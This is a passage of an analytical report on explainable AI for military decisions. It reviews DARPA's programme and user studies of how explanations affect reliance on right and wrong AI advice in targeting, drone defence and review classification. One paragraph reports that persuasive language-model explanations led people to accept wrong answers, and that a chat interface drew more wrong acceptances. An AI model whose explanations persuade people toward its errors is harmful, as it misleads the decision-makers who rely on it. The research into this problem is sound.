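Two of the team projects show why DARPA was right to separate its measures. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built an explainer for software that looks for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, in medical images. It showed radiologists a few training examples chosen to teach them how the software had reached its decision. According to Turek, the radiologists could then predict the software's answer better than the patient's condition, so a good mental model of the software didn't make them equally good at diagnosis. Similarly, an analyst might be able to predict how a recogniser will label a vehicle without knowing what the vehicle is.

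In the other project, a team at the University of California, Berkeley used explanations to correct a classifier without involving a user. Its method, Guided Zoom, finds the part of a picture that the network relied on and compares it with the evidence the network used for the predicted category in training. If the two don't match, the method can choose a different category. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. DARPA had initially assumed that explainability tends to reduce accuracy, but Rudin calls this a myth, and these small gains are consistent with her view.

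### What DARPA dropped, and what followed

The managers had planned for all the teams to work on common test problems in the second phase, but they dropped the plan to let the teams explore a wider range of subjects. That was a reasonable choice for research, though it means nobody can rank the 11 approaches or say which would suit an intelligence analyst best.

The psychology team was also supposed to produce a computational model of explanation and check it against the experiments, but this proved too ambitious and it delivered descriptive models instead. The Naval Research Laboratory devised a system for scoring the quality of the teams' user studies, including their choice of task, participants and analysis. By the end, the managers had concluded that no single form of explanation suits every user, and that developers still lacked well-established ways to measure whether an explanation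 works.

DARPA collected the programme's code, papers and reports in a public toolkit, XAITK. Turek also outlined work on the harder problem of how to judge decisions that have no agreed right answer, such as those where every option does serious harm. The proposal is to give the same scenarios to an AI system and a group of human decision-makers, describe how each tends to choose, and measure how closely the descriptions match. A close match would show that the system chooses as the group does, but not that the group chooses well.

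### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a flaw in the usual evidence for explanations. In many earlier experiments, people made better decisions when the AI explained itself, but the AI alone would have done better than both together. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. When the AI is so much more accurate than the person, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will raise the score, so an explanation could raise it without helping anyone spot the AI's errors.

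They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the test questions. In the review tasks, workers earned a few cents for each correct decision and a bonus if they exceeded 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by copying the AI. Each condition had around 100 people.

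On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82%. People who could see the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, better than either partner alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer brought no further gain, with a score of 88%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern, with no significant benefit from explanations over confidence alone. The researchers suspected that the explanations were poor, so they also tried some written or selected by a person, but these didn't help significantly either.

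The averages don't show that, on the beer reviews and the test questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern seems to contradict DARPA's finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong.

The book reviews suggest how both could be true. When the AI was wrong about a review, explanations improved accuracy by 5% over showing the AI's confidence alone. Most people could recognise these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less. Whether an explanation exposes or hides an error may depend on whether the user can judge the reason independently. If so, explanations would be more useful when an officer can look up the reason, for example through a link to a report.

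Explanations from language models can have the same weakness. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people relied on the AI more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations made them less discerning, because much of the extra reliance came on questions where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, and participants who received the most persuasive explanations took much longer to answer.

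### Counting right and wrong advice

A single accuracy figure cannot show this kind of trade-off. A tester has to count how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) includes enough figures to estimate both.

The software in the experiment detects cyberattacks on drones. Each of 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, reviewed the same 20 verdicts, of which 14 were right and six were wrong. A third saw only the verdicts, and another third also had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The rest could ask a language model questions about the same evidence. The researchers deliberately included wrong verdicts with high confidence scores and right ones with low scores, so participants could not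 use the software's confidence to tell which verdicts were right.

Participants who saw only the verdict agreed with the software 74% of the time and were right 62% of the time. Suppose they accepted R right verdicts and W wrong ones, and could only accept or reject each. Then:

R + W = 0.74 × 20 = 14.8

R + (6 − W) = 0.62 × 20 = 12.4

The solution is R = 10.6 and W = 4.2. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

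| Average per participant | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Right advice rejected | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| **Appropriate reliance** | **62%** | **74%** | **71%** |

Appropriate reliance here is the number of times participants accepted right advice plus the number of times they rejected wrong advice, divided by 20. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 70%. The dashboard group scored 4 points above that and the chat group only 1 point above, while the group without explanations scored below 70%. Some of the dashboard group's advantage may come from the drone data on the dashboard rather than the explanations, because the group without explanations didn't see that data.

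For military use, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. Compared with people who saw only the verdict, the chat group accepted 2.4 more right verdicts and 0.6 more wrong ones, a ratio of four to one. If accepting a wrong verdict does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the chat interface was worse than no explanation. A commander would presumably consider striking a school far more than four times as bad as missing a truck. However, the difference of 0.6 is small for groups of 19 people and could be due to chance.

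Nguyen and colleagues also recorded participants' answers before they used the interface. When the software was wrong and a participant had started with the right answer, they kept it 57% of the time if they saw only the verdict, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chat. The explanations therefore seem to have led many people to abandon correct judgements. In the table, however, the dashboard group accepted no more wrong advice than the verdict-only group. The dashboard may have helped other participants reject verdicts they had first believed, or the groups may have started with different answers.

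Participants rated the chat slightly higher than the dashboard for usefulness (4.10 against 3.90), trust (4.23 against 4.20) and their own understanding (3.78 against 3.68), even though the chat led to more wrong acceptances. A buyer who relied on a satisfaction survey would therefore have picked the chat.

Professionals can also value explanations that don't help them perform well. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), practitioners who score medical recordings gave an average trust rating of 8.4 to their own manual scoring, 7.3 to a black-box assistant and 8.8 to one that explained itself. One participant found the explanations helpful but performed poorly with them, which the researchers describe as a strong sign of misplaced trust. The effect on opinions also varies. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), which tested interfaces for high-stakes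 decisions, written explanations did not reliably change how accurate participants thought the AI was. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* cites a survey that found such user studies often had inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance.

### Experiments on military decisions

Very few of these participants were soldiers. The closest large experiments on military tasks measured how much people rely on a machine's advice when it comes without an explanation.

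Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets later completed. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI, compared with 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a short introductory course could make staff more likely to defer to a targeting system, and only deeper training would make them less likely to. But the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. These percentages also combine responses to right and wrong advice, and changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong.

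In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for young members of the public. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and AI background.

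The cadets were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who can't do the task has little basis for rejecting bad advice. The gap remained after an adjustment that included practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. Military training may account for some of the rest, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they did not test that directly.

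They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and 44% of rounds included AI advice, so there should be about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

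Australian researchers tested a simpler aid, software that labels objects on a screen, for example as a person or a vehicle. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put participants in simulated battlefield scenes, some with labels, and asked them whether to shoot. The labels made no significant difference in straightforward situations, where participants were confident in what they could see. This fits DARPA's finding that help is useful only when the task is hard enough. The result is weak evidence about radar images, which most people cannot read unaided.

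*Black Box Warfare*, the experiment with Israeli military personnel, did include explanatory features. According to the abstract, which Schneier reprints, participants showed algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear, and the features encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations". A reader who summarised the paper's tables under the post adds that men, participants with conservative views and those who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. An explanation is therefore only one influence on an approval, and perhaps not the largest. Another reader wondered whether participants were more careful than usual because they knew researchers were studying them. That could apply to every experiment of this kind, and an officer who has already reviewed many recommendations during a night shift may behave differently.

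None of these experiments appears to have tested how soldiers under time pressure respond to both right and wrong advice, with and without reasons. A targeting headquarters would need such a test, and DARPA's four conditions would be a good basis for it.

### Designs that make people check

Showing the AI's confidence has the best measured result and takes only a glance to read. People shown it improved from 82% to 89% on the beer reviews, although that gain also includes the benefit of seeing the AI's answer. The confidence scores have to be reliable. The network that Bansal and colleagues used produced unreliable scores at first, so they corrected them using separate data before showing them to anyone. Nobody has the data to do this for a radar recogniser on unfamiliar ground. Even reliable scores may not improve decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI* describes an experiment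 with 72 people whose trust rose and fell with the AI's confidence, but whose final decisions were no more accurate.

Another approach is to show evidence against the AI's answer as well as evidence for it. Bansal and colleagues tried this in an "adaptive" design. When the AI's confidence was above about 89%, the display highlighted only the words that supported its answer. Below that, it also highlighted the strongest evidence for the alternative. In one example, the AI wrongly classified a book review as positive with 62.7% confidence, so the display also highlighted the most negative sentence.

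People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy was not significantly better than with confidence alone. One reason may be that doubting the AI's answer is easier than finding the right one. The design also gives no warning when the AI is confident but wrong, which might be the kind of error that worries a commander most. Of the AI's eight errors in each set of reviews, seven came with a counter-argument and one did not.

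A recogniser's display has the same limitation if it lists contrary evidence only when the score is low. The Navy's display after the Vincennes disaster always listed the evidence against an assessment, which avoids this limitation but gives the officer more to read.

Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the machine's should make them less dependent on it. Both Kahn and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues did this, but with every participant, so neither experiment measured its effect. It does not guarantee independence, because participants with the chat interface still gave up a correct first answer 89% of the time when the software was wrong. They may have needed a reason to defend that answer, such as having to write down which evidence the software had got wrong.

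Nguyen and colleagues recommend such features, which make users stop and verify before they decide, but did not test any. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that supports the idea. The review found that the most effective designs encouraged critical thinking and independent checks. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

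The best design probably varies with the job. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the value of a given kind of support depends on the task. It describes an experiment that reveals the AI's prediction and its explanation at separate stages to measure the effect of each. It also recommends judging a design by how well people recover from the AI's errors, not only by how confident they feel. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reviews which found that most explanations researchers have tested are fixed displays, so there is less evidence on explanations that let users ask questions or try out changes.

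Few of these experiments report how much time their designs add, though this would often decide whether a headquarters could use them. If recording a first judgement takes 20 seconds, 1,000 recommendations a day would require about five and a half hours of staff time, which several teams could share. Staff could easily spare that time for recommendations about buildings, which do not move. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide would use a third of that minute recording the judgement.

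In training, a unit's instructors could also mix known mistakes into the software's recommendations and record how often officers accept or reject right and wrong advice with each type of display. They would have to combine the results of many officers, because six wrong recommendations per person are too few to show much. They should also vary the share of mistakes, because officers who know that six in every 20 recommendations are wrong will look for them, and in service the mistakes may be much rarer and easier to miss.
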